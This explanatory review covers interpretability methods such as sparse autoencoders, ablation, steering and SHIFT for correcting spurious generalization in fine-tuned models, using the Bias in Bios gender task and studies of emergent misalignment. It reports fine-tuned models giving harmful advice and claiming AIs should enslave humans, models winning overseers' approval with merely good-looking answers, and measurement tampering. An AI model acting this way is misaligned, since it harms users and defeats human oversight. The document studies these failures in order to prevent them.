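# Using Interpretability to Correct Unintended Generalization in Fine-Tuned Models

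## How a fine-tuned model learns the wrong rule

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A hospital can fine-tune a general language model to sort clinical notes, and a software firm can fine-tune the same model on its own code. Both avoid most of the cost of training because the model has already learned language. Many developers cut the cost further with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank update that is added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries, a rank-32 update has 256,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

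Fine-tuning can also teach a model something its trainers did not intend. For example, a classifier trained to recognise professions may sort people by gender, and a model trained on faulty code may give dangerous advice about marriage. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have proposed finding the concept inside the network that underlies the unwanted behaviour, then removing it, penalising it or steering the model away from it. Anyone who argues for these methods has to show that they work better than simpler remedies, such as changing the training data, rewording the prompt or stopping training early.

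### Two rules that fit the same data

In the most studied small example, classifiers predict a person's occupation from an online biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) found that differences in accuracy between men and women followed the existing gender imbalance of the occupations. Deleting first names and pronouns did not remove all of the bias, because other words served as proxies for gender. The dataset holds over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, according to *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024).

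Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, cut a worst case out of these data. Their "ambiguous" training set contains only male professors and female nurses. Their "balanced" test set has equal numbers of all four combinations. Two rules fit the training set perfectly:

| Person | In the training set? | Answer by profession | Answer by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | yes | professor | professor |
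| Female nurse | yes | nurse | nurse |
| Female professor | no | professor | nurse |
| Male nurse | no | nurse | professor |

Here, gender is a *spurious cue*, a property that predicts the training labels but that the trainer doesn't want the model to use. Biographies of female professors and male nurses, labelled by profession, would be *disambiguating data*, meaning labelled examples in which the spurious cue and the intended signal disagree. For a model trained only on the ambiguous set, they are also *out-of-distribution*, or unlike the training data.

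A low training loss does not determine which rule a model has learned. Suppose a toy classifier labels the person in a text as a nurse or a professor. Its score is a·g + b·p, where g is the person's gender (+1 for female, −1 for male), p is the profession the text describes (+1 for nurse, −1 for professor), and a and b are the weights that training adjusts. A positive score means "nurse". In the training data, every nurse is female and every professor is male, so g = p and the loss depends only on a + b. Under the usual logistic loss, the settings (a, b) = (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2.5, 2.5) all give ln(1 + e⁻⁵), about 0.0067. But for a male nurse, with g = −1 and p = +1, the first classifier scores −5 and is wrong, the second scores +5 and is right, and the third scores 0, which favors neither profession.

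The rule the model learns then depends on things other than the labels. Suppose the network represents gender three times as strongly as profession, so that the score is 3a·g + b·p. Gradient descent from zero raises a three times as fast as b, so gender ends up with nine times the influence of profession on the score, and the model classifies the male nurse as a professor. The strength of the correlation also matters. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), networks learned a shortcut more easily the more closely it tracked the true label, and in the ambiguous set gender tracks the label exactly.

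Simplicity also influences which rule a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data. If that rule takes k bits to describe and the learner has n examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new data from the same distribution is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For k = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.7%. The bound is the same for a gender rule and a profession rule of equal length. If both fit the data and the gender rule is shorter, the learner will choose the gender rule. In the paper's example from arithmetic reasoning, an intermediate value happened to equal the final answer throughout the training domain, so a model could learn to copy that value without solving the problem.

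Testing on held-out examples does not expose the fault either, as long as they come from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found that they behaved differently under changed conditions. They distinguish this from cases where a spurious cue improves accuracy on the training distribution, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which carried information that the rest of the image lacked. The ambiguous biographies are a purer case of underspecification, because a profession classifier could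 have scored perfectly on them, yet the classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on them predicted gender much better than profession.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular behaviour, such as measuring accuracy separately for the four groups in the table. When a stress test reveals a fault, disambiguating data can often repair it. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier methods for removing spurious cues depended on such data, but for some tasks nobody can supply it. For instance, the examples of each class may come from a different source, which leaves its own traces in them. Or human overseers may reward a model for answers that look good to them, on tasks where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" predict the reward equally well. If interpretability has an advantage over other methods,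 it is most likely on tasks like these.

### Emergent misalignment

Training data can leave the same gap when a model writes free text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer consisted of code with a security vulnerability and no comment on it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also opens the copy to every user of the machine. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and it said that AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI.

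On a selected set of such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues used the term *emergent misalignment* for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The effect can occur without insecure code or even supervised examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced it with reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

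Again, two rules fit the data. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and the broad rule is to give harmful answers in general, including insecure code. They lead to the same output on all 6,000 training examples but to different answers in the unhappy marriage example. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat the effect as shortcut learning and describe the coding task and a malicious persona as "statistically indistinguishable" in the data. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this reading. When they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it openly, for instance for teaching purposes, the broad misalignment did not appear. Giving users insecure code they asked for doesn't harm them, so these examples no longer support the broad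 rule.

The comparison with the biographies is imperfect, because a trainer who worries about gender knows which groups to test, whereas nobody had much reason to ask a coding model about marriage. A fine-tuned model also follows the broad rule more on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning. This makes emergent misalignment look more like ordinary generalization, which is strongest near the training data, than like a complete change of character.

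Early stopping would be a simple remedy if the model learned the task before it became misaligned. Betley and colleagues checked this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, testing the model every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to diverge in alignment from models trained on secure code. Their coding behaviour had diverged somewhat earlier, but they were still improving at the task after that point. Stopping at step 40 would therefore have ended training before they had fully learned the task, and Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a sufficient fix.

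### Activations, directions and features

The interpretability methods work on *activations*, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at a given layer while processing an input. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough for an illustration.

A *direction* is a line in activation space along which the network represents a concept. A common way to find one is to subtract averages. If the mean activation is (4, 1, 2) over biographies of women and (1, 1, 2) over biographies of men, the difference is (3, 0, 0), and scaling it to unit length gives the gender direction v = (1, 0, 0). *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) computes an "evil" direction this way, from a model's answers under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one.

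Subtraction requires the researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, it decomposes an activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each unit vector vᵢ is a dictionary entry that researchers call a *feature* or latent. The coefficient fᵢ(x) measures how strongly the feature is active on this input, and is zero for most features. The vector b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. An encoder computes the coefficients by multiplying x by a matrix, adding a bias and applying a nonlinearity such as ReLU. A decoder then multiplies the coefficients by a second matrix, whose columns are the vectors vᵢ, as *Discovering Millions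 of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionaries of Marks and colleagues have 64 times as many features as the activation has entries.

Take x = (3.2, 2.1, 0.1), from the biography of a female nurse. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for female-associated language, v₁ = (1, 0, 0), active at strength 3, and one for nursing, v₂ = (0, 1, 0), active at strength 2. With b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the reconstruction is (3.1, 2.1, 0.1) and the error is (0.1, 0, 0).

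*Ablation* removes a feature or direction from the activations. Ablating the feature v₁ changes its coefficient from 3 to 0, which gives (0.2, 2.1, 0.1). Ablating the direction v subtracts everything that lies along it, x − (x·v)v, which gives (0, 2.1, 0.1). These results are close, but they can differ more when other features overlap with the direction. For example, if another biography activates a feature for hospital wards, (0.6, 0.8, 0), at strength 5, that feature contributes (3, 4, 0). Ablating the gender direction reduces this to (0, 4, 0), which damages the ward concept. Ablating the gender feature leaves the ward contribution intact, but later layers may still infer gender from its 3 units along the gender direction.

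*Steering* strengthens or weakens a concept by adding a multiple of a direction v to the activation x, giving x + αv. With α = −2 the nurse's activation becomes (1.2, 2.1, 0.1), and with α = +2 it becomes (5.2, 2.1, 0.1). Ablation removes however much of the concept an input has, whereas steering moves every input by the same amount, so with α = −2 an activation with no gender content, (0, 2.1, 0.1), would become (−2, 2.1, 0.1).

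These operations depend on the quality of the directions they use. In Marks and colleagues' work, SAE errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and ablating a feature does not remove information contained in the error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a large dictionary may also split a broad concept into fragments, with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. It may also merge factors that often occur together, and a merged "female nurse" feature would be a poor target for ablation because it combines gender with profession. Features can also differ between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which extremely large activation values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. On average,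 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second training run. Handling that direction separately raised the share of matching features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, so this problem looks largely fixable.

A direction found in one fine-tuned model does not always carry over to another. Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions in the open model Olmo by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions from training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical model made that model more misaligned.

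### Where a correction can act

A developer can intervene on the data or reward, during training, or after training. After training, the developer can ablate or steer activations while the model runs. This requires no new training run, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs them without the edit gets the uncorrected model. Kaczér and colleagues want to prevent a broadly misaligned model from being created at all, so they set such methods aside.

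During training, the trainer can change the computation or the loss to make the unwanted lesson harder to learn. They can ablate a concept throughout fine-tuning, penalise features that grow, or steer the model towards the unwanted trait by adding a vector. If the added vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it, and the trainer removes the vector afterwards. Inoculation prompting does much the same with words, by asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompt and dropping that prompt at test time.

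Developers can change the training data by removing examples, rewriting them, or adding others that the unwanted rule fits poorly. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is changing what earns reward. Interpretability can help choose the examples, but much of this work doesn't require examining the model's internals.

Each of these has a *non-interpretability baseline*, a remedy that uses only data, prompts, outputs or general regularisation and does not identify any internal concept. Examples include inoculation prompting and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the fine-tuned and original models, though the penalty discourages both wanted and unwanted changes.

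### Two tests

A correction must reduce the unwanted behaviour while still letting the model learn the intended task. It is trivial to do only one of these. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a dataset of bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of its answers to general questions and 0.23% of its answers to medical questions were misaligned. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 19.75% and 51.73%. Leaving the model untrained avoids the unwanted behaviour and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the task, but neither does both. An ideal correction would keep the general figure near 0.08% and let the medical figure reach about 52%. Bad medical advice counts as success here because it is the *in-domain task*, the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning data teach. The experiment tests whether a method can teach that behaviour without also making the model's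 other answers misaligned.

On the balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting gender should fall to 50%, the level of chance, while accuracy at predicting profession stays high. Researchers also report accuracy on the worst of the four groups, because an average can hide poor accuracy on one of them. For example, a classifier that uses only gender gets half the professions right on average but none in its worst group.

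Misalignment in free text is harder to score. Kaczér and colleagues have a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and they count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A correction that made the model incoherent would therefore lower the count, so they report incoherent answers separately. They also check that the method does not prevent the model from learning harmless tasks.

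In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) apply the same caution by counting as emergent misalignment only an increase that fine-tuning causes outside the training domain and that does not come from lost capability. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored each on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Lost capability may account for part of Ministral's score, since the model also dropped 6.7 percentage points on capability benchmarks. Qwen's score may be low because the training had little effect, as LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

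The choice of questions matters as much. Most studies of emergent misalignment use the eight questions from Betley and colleagues' original experiments, or an extended set of fifty-six. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on those eight questions, but their discriminatory answers rose by an average of 0.18 on the scale that Domingues and colleagues use. A correction could therefore pass the first test on the standard questions without reducing that rise.

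## SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues assembled the set of male professors and female nurses to test their correction method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which relies on human judgement instead of disambiguating data. A person reviews the SAE features that the classifier depends on and switches off those unrelated to profession. This 2024 experiment led to later methods that remove concepts during training and to several benchmarks for SAEs.

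The procedure starts from a trained classifier, its training data and a set of SAEs for the network underneath it:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data while the ablation stays in place.

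### Indirect effects

An SAE dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features for each part of the network, far too many for a person to read. Marks and colleagues choose which ones to read by their *indirect effect*, a quantity from the statistics of causation. Let m be a number that the model's output determines, such as its loss, and let a be an activation somewhere inside the model. The indirect effect of a on m for a pair of inputs is

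IE(m; a; x_clean, x_patch) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The expression do(a = a_patch) means running the model on x_clean but overwriting a with its value on x_patch. The model then computes everything after a using the new value. For example, x_clean could be "The teacher", x_patch "The teachers", and m the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If overwriting one feature raises m sharply, the model uses that feature to choose the verb.

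Biographies do not come in such pairs, so for the classifier Marks and colleagues overwrite the feature with zero:

IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here m can be −log C(y|x), the classifier's loss on the correct label y. A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. On the ambiguous set, gender features can score as highly as profession features.

An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every feature. *Attribution patching* avoids this with a straight-line approximation:

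ÎE_atp = ∇ₐm |_(a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm is the rate at which m changes for small changes in a, and the formula multiplies this rate by the full change in a. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all features at once.

The approximation fails where m curves. Suppose a gender feature is active at strength f = 3, and the classifier's score for the right answer is 2f − 1. The loss, ln(1 + e^−(2f−1)), is 0.007 at f = 3 and 1.313 at f = 0, so removing the feature raises the loss by about 1.31. But the score at f = 3 is already so high that the loss is almost flat, with a slope of −0.0134, so attribution patching estimates the effect as −0.0134 × −3 = 0.04. Marks and colleagues kept features with an effect above 0.1 in their smaller model. At that threshold, this estimate would exclude the feature even though the toy classifier depends on it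 entirely.

*Integrated gradients* reduces the error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values:

ÎE_ig = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm |_(α·a_clean + (1−α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean), with α = 0, 1/N, …, (N−1)/N

With N = 10, the value Marks and colleagues use, the estimate for the toy feature is 1.53. That is somewhat too high, but the feature would now easily make the list. They used this version, which takes more computation, because they found that attribution patching in real models was accurate for most features but too low for some in the earliest layers. The computation required grows with N and with the depth of the network, because two features cannot share a calculation if one feeds into the other.

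They sum each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, average these sums over biographies, and keep the feature if the average's absolute value exceeds the threshold.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues call the surviving features and the connections between them a *sparse feature circuit*. Its nodes, the only part SHIFT edits, are SAE features and SAE error terms. Its edges measure how much an earlier node affects m through its direct influence on a later one, estimated with the same kind of linear approximation.

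They checked on a grammatical task whether such circuits describe what a model does. The model had to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have", and they replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value. If m(C) is the resulting performance, m(M) that of the full model and m(∅) the performance when all nodes take their averages, then the circuit's *faithfulness* is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

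A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well alone as the full model. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters, and about 500 did in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Circuits built from single neurons instead of features needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to score 0.5.

The comparison is biased towards the features, because the circuits also contain error terms, each of which can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream, the main channel between layers, severely disrupted the model. A circuit small enough to label by hand also accounts for less of the model's behaviour. For sentences in which a relative clause separates subject and verb, the circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated in Pythia had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only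 0.21. Inspecting such a small circuit reveals the strongest contributions to a behaviour but misses many weaker ones.

### The experiment on biographies

Marks and colleagues turned Pythia-70M into a profession classifier without changing the language model. They averaged its penultimate-layer activations over all the tokens of a biography and trained a linear classification head on the averages, using logistic regression for one pass through the ambiguous set. This is very light fine-tuning, because the language model already represents both gender and profession, and the head learns only how much weight to give each. Success here therefore doesn't show that a method can undo changes to the network's own weights.

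The circuit for this classifier contained 67 features. To interpret each one, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages from The Pile, a large public text corpus, where it was most active, and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, and 43 of the 46 features for the Gemma classifier. On Gemma, they also left alone a group of features that fire mainly on the marker at the start of a text. Such features can have large effects on the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them.

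The judgements were fairly easy to make. Marks and colleagues asked raters to score the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 most influential features in the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so members of the public might have agreed less.

After ablating the rejected features, they retrained only the classification head, again on the ambiguous set. They used the balanced set for evaluation and to choose where to attach the head on Gemma. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous data, so they chose the one where the uncorrected classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

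### Results

All figures are percentages on the balanced set. "Gender" counts the classifier's answers as guesses at gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
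| Random feature ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The four groups are equal in size, so accuracy on the people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) is P + G − 50, where P is the profession score and G is the gender score. Accuracy on the people who do not fit it (female professors and male nurses) is P − G + 50. The original Pythia classifier was therefore 99.3% accurate on people who fit the pattern and 24.5% accurate on those who do not. SHIFT without retraining lowered the first figure to 92.5% and raised the second to 84.5%.

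The oracle is a classifier trained on correctly labelled balanced data, which the trainer lacks. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's average accuracy on both models, but on Pythia its worst-group accuracy was still 2.9 points lower.

Concept bottleneck probing, which Marks and colleagues adapted from work on image classifiers, also needs no disambiguating labels. They listed 20 keywords for the task, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and subtracted the average of all 20 internal vectors from the model's vector for each keyword. They then trained a linear classifier using only each biography's cosine similarity to the 20 resulting vectors. The classifier can still pick up gender through these similarities. If the vector for "nurse" points partly in a female direction, biographies of women will score higher on it, and the gender score of 60.1 on Pythia suggests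 that something like this happened.

A skyline is a comparison that uses information SHIFT is not allowed to have. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender, then ablated the same number of features as the human judges had rejected. On Pythia, the skyline did no better than human judgement on average, and it did worse on the worst group (62.9 against 76.0). On Gemma, it did better on both measures. The skyline is not a strict upper limit, because it selects features for their effect on predicting gender, regardless of any harm to predicting profession.

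The neuron skyline does the same with neurons, setting them to their average values. On Pythia it left the gender score at 73.2, and on Gemma it made the classifier worse. The neurons that matter most for gender also carry information about profession, so removing the gender information damages the profession information too. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Ablating randomly chosen SAE features had no effect, so the improvement came from the choice of features.

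On Gemma, SHIFT depended on retraining. Without it, profession accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 90.2% for concept bottleneck probing, and the classifier classified only half of the worst group correctly. Gender no longer explained the errors, since accuracy was 77.5% on people who fit the pattern and 74.5% on people who broke it. A likelier cause is that the head had put most of its weight on gender. In the previous section's toy classifier, gender had nine times the influence of profession, so removing it leaves a weak signal that small disturbances can obscure. Retraining strengthens that signal because only profession can now reduce the loss. The gender score stayed within 2.4 points of chance on both models, although the head could in principle have relearned gender from traces left by the ablation.

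Better SAEs reduce the need for retraining. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with specialised SAEs, designed to capture rare concepts that general SAEs miss. Profession accuracy rose only from 88.5 to 90.2, but worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0 to 88.5, close to what Marks and colleagues had reached by retraining. The extra features captured part of what had been SAE error, which a person cannot interpret or selectively remove.

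### Simpler ways to get the same result

The most obvious remedy, deleting the words that reveal gender, is missing from these comparisons. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tried this by removing pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies, then training an ordinary linear classifier on the ambiguous set. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. Marks has since agreed that the simpler method matches SHIFT on this task.

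Those figures come from a classifier attached to layer 1 of Pythia. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had attached theirs, deletion gave only 86.5%, below SHIFT with or without retraining. A trainer with no balanced data would need another reason to choose layer 1. Deletion also requires the trainer to know that gender is the problem and that a short list of words expresses it. Across all 28 occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns was not enough. SHIFT is supposed to work even if nobody knows the spurious cue in advance, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because the people who judged the features had designed the test around gender.

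The same post also examined which of the 55 ablated features accounted for the improvement. Ten of them belong to the SAE directly after the embedding layer, where each token's vector does not yet include information from its context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from features that detect particular words, and removing such features is close to deleting the words. A classifier trained on the edited biographies reached 92.7% using another model's embeddings and none of its later layers. The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, but does not claim that the method is bad.

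Results on a larger model support the same conclusion. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) extended the comparison to Gemma-2-9B. SHIFT with retraining had beaten concept bottleneck probing on the worst group by 21.3 points on Pythia and by 6.2 on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT with retraining scored 90.3, concept bottleneck probing 91.5, and the oracle 90.5. With a capable enough model, concept bottleneck probing, which uses a list of 20 profession words, does as well as SHIFT, which requires reading through dozens of features, so the task no longer distinguishes the methods.

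Yin and colleagues also replaced the indirect effects with the weights of a sparse linear classifier, which they fitted directly to the SAE features of a single layer. They ranked the features by the size of these weights and removed by hand those related to gender. With retraining, this reached profession accuracies of 94.2%, 95.1% and 96.9% on the three models, against 93.1%, 94.2% and 96.0% in their own runs of SHIFT. On the largest model, finding the features took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time a person needs to interpret them. So this task does not require the causal estimates in SHIFT's first step. The human judgement in its second step is harder to replace, although *SAEBench* (2025) has automated it to score the quality of SAEs.

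### Behaviourally identical classifiers

Removing gender from biographies was meant as a small example of a more general problem. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024), an AI Alignment Forum post, calls two classifiers *behaviourally identical* on a distribution of inputs if they give the same output on every input drawn from it. A perfect gender classifier and a perfect profession classifier are behaviourally identical on the ambiguous set.

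Marks poses a problem in which a trainer has two such classifiers, one of which reaches its answers in the intended way. The trainer can draw inputs from an ambiguous distribution Dₐ, part of a wider task distribution D, and must work out which classifier is more accurate on all of D. The trainer may look at the classifiers' internal activations but may not use labelled examples on which they disagree, since the trainer could then count the mistakes.

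The problem has two forms, which differ in what else the trainer may see:

| | Inputs from the rest of D | Labels for those inputs | In the biography task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed form | yes | no | The trainer can read biographies of male nurses and female professors but has no labels for them |
| Hard form | no | no | The trainer has only male professors and female nurses |

In the relaxed form, the trainer can find inputs on which the classifiers disagree and study the network's internal activity on them. Marks would rather see progress on the hard form because he is unsure whether trainers will have many such inputs in practice. Both forms let the trainer use general text, such as the language model's original training corpus.

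Marks posed the problem because he worries about human oversight. Overseers usually compare models' outputs and reward the better one, which does not help if they cannot tell a good model's outputs from a bad model's. He therefore proposes *cognition-based oversight*, which means judging a model by how it arrives at its outputs. In the biography experiment, 55 of the 67 influential features were irrelevant to profession, which was a sign, even before any ablation, that the classifier would generalise badly. The experiment has one classifier, whereas the formal problem has two. Marks thinks this makes the task harder, if anything, because there is no good classifier to compare with the bad one.

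### Whether The Pile supplies the missing examples

A commenter on the post doubted that the experiment belonged to the hard form. Marks and colleagues had used The Pile both to train their SAEs and to interpret the features. A corpus of that size surely contains texts about male nurses and female professors, on which a gender classifier and a profession classifier would disagree. If the interpretations depend on those texts, SHIFT uses unlabeled disambiguating inputs and is closer to the relaxed form.

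Marks replied that he strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. Some features are active only on female pronouns, and a person would notice this in biographies of female nurses too. The ambiguous set cannot rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considered this far-fetched. He conceded that such alternatives might be much harder to rule out with larger models and subtler behaviours.

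The reply is a prediction, and a simple way to test it would be to have people label the 67 features using only the ambiguous biographies, then compare their decisions with the original ones. For this task Marks is probably right. "She" and "RN" are different words that occur in different places, even in a biography of a female nurse, so a feature that responds to one of them is easy to recognise. Deleting words works so well for the same reason. But the reply does not cover how the SAEs were trained. An SAE trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses would be less likely to represent gender and profession separately, and might merge them into features that nobody could cleanly remove. Marks's rules permit training on general text, so the SHIFT experiment still counts as an instance of the hard form, but the variety of that text may be part of why it succeeded.

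### Truth and what smart humans believe

Marks expects the same procedure to fail on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a language model knows more than the smartest humans, and two classifiers built on it label statements as true or false. The good classifier's label depends on whether the model believes the statement, and the bad one's depends on whether smart humans would believe it. The two always agree on statements that humans can reliably check, and a trainer can provide trustworthy labels only for those statements.

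Marks thinks it should still be possible to find the influential features, but a person would have trouble judging them. The bad classifier may depend on a feature for "true according to smart humans", which the inspector has to distinguish from a feature for "true". Researchers currently interpret a feature mostly by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. The two features would be active or inactive together on every statement the inspector can verify. They would differ only on statements about which smart humans are wrong, where the inspector is likely to be wrong too. The Pile could help with gender because a reader can see that a nurse is male, but more text does not help here because a reader cannot see that a shared belief is false. Telling the two features apart is therefore as hard as telling the two classifiers apart.

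Marks suggests interpreting features by their role in the network, meaning which other features feed into them and which they influence. For example, a feature for human belief might draw on information about people that a feature for truth would not use. Marks and colleagues had catalogued thousands of automatically discovered circuits that could be used for this, but he describes that work as rough and does not know whether such a catalogue would help.

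Marks also suggests looking for problems where the features are easy to judge even though the behaviour is not. His main candidate is measurement tampering, in which a system makes its sensors report success regardless of what has happened. For example, a classifier meant to report whether the contents of a vault are safe might instead predict whether the camera footage will look normal. The two predictions agree as long as nobody interferes with the cameras. Marks expects the faulty classifier to depend on information about the cameras for every input, while one that worked as intended would not need it. An inspector could recognise a camera feature without knowing whether anyone has robbed the vault.

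## Automated versions of SHIFT in benchmarks and image models

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of features for every classifier, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) automated it as a test called *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), which later became one of the eight measures in *SAEBench*. SCR starts from the same kind of biased profession classifier, but uses a second classifier, trained to recognise gender, to select the features to ablate.

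### How a probe replaces the human judge

Both classifiers are *probes*, small linear classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The gender probe ranks the SAE's features by an attribution score:

Iᵢ = (vᵢ · p)(mean activation for women − mean activation for men)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and p is the probe's weight vector. Take p = (2, 0, 0) and the two features from the earlier toy example. If the female-language feature (1, 0, 0) has an average activation of 3 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's, it scores 2 × 2.8 = 5.6. The hospital-ward feature (0.6, 0.8, 0) overlaps with the gender direction, but it scores 0 if its average activation is the same for both sexes.

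The test sets the features with the largest absolute scores to zero, usually 20 of them, and measures how well the biased classifier now predicts profession on the balanced set. It adds the SAE's reconstruction error back unchanged, so any gender information in the error survives. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

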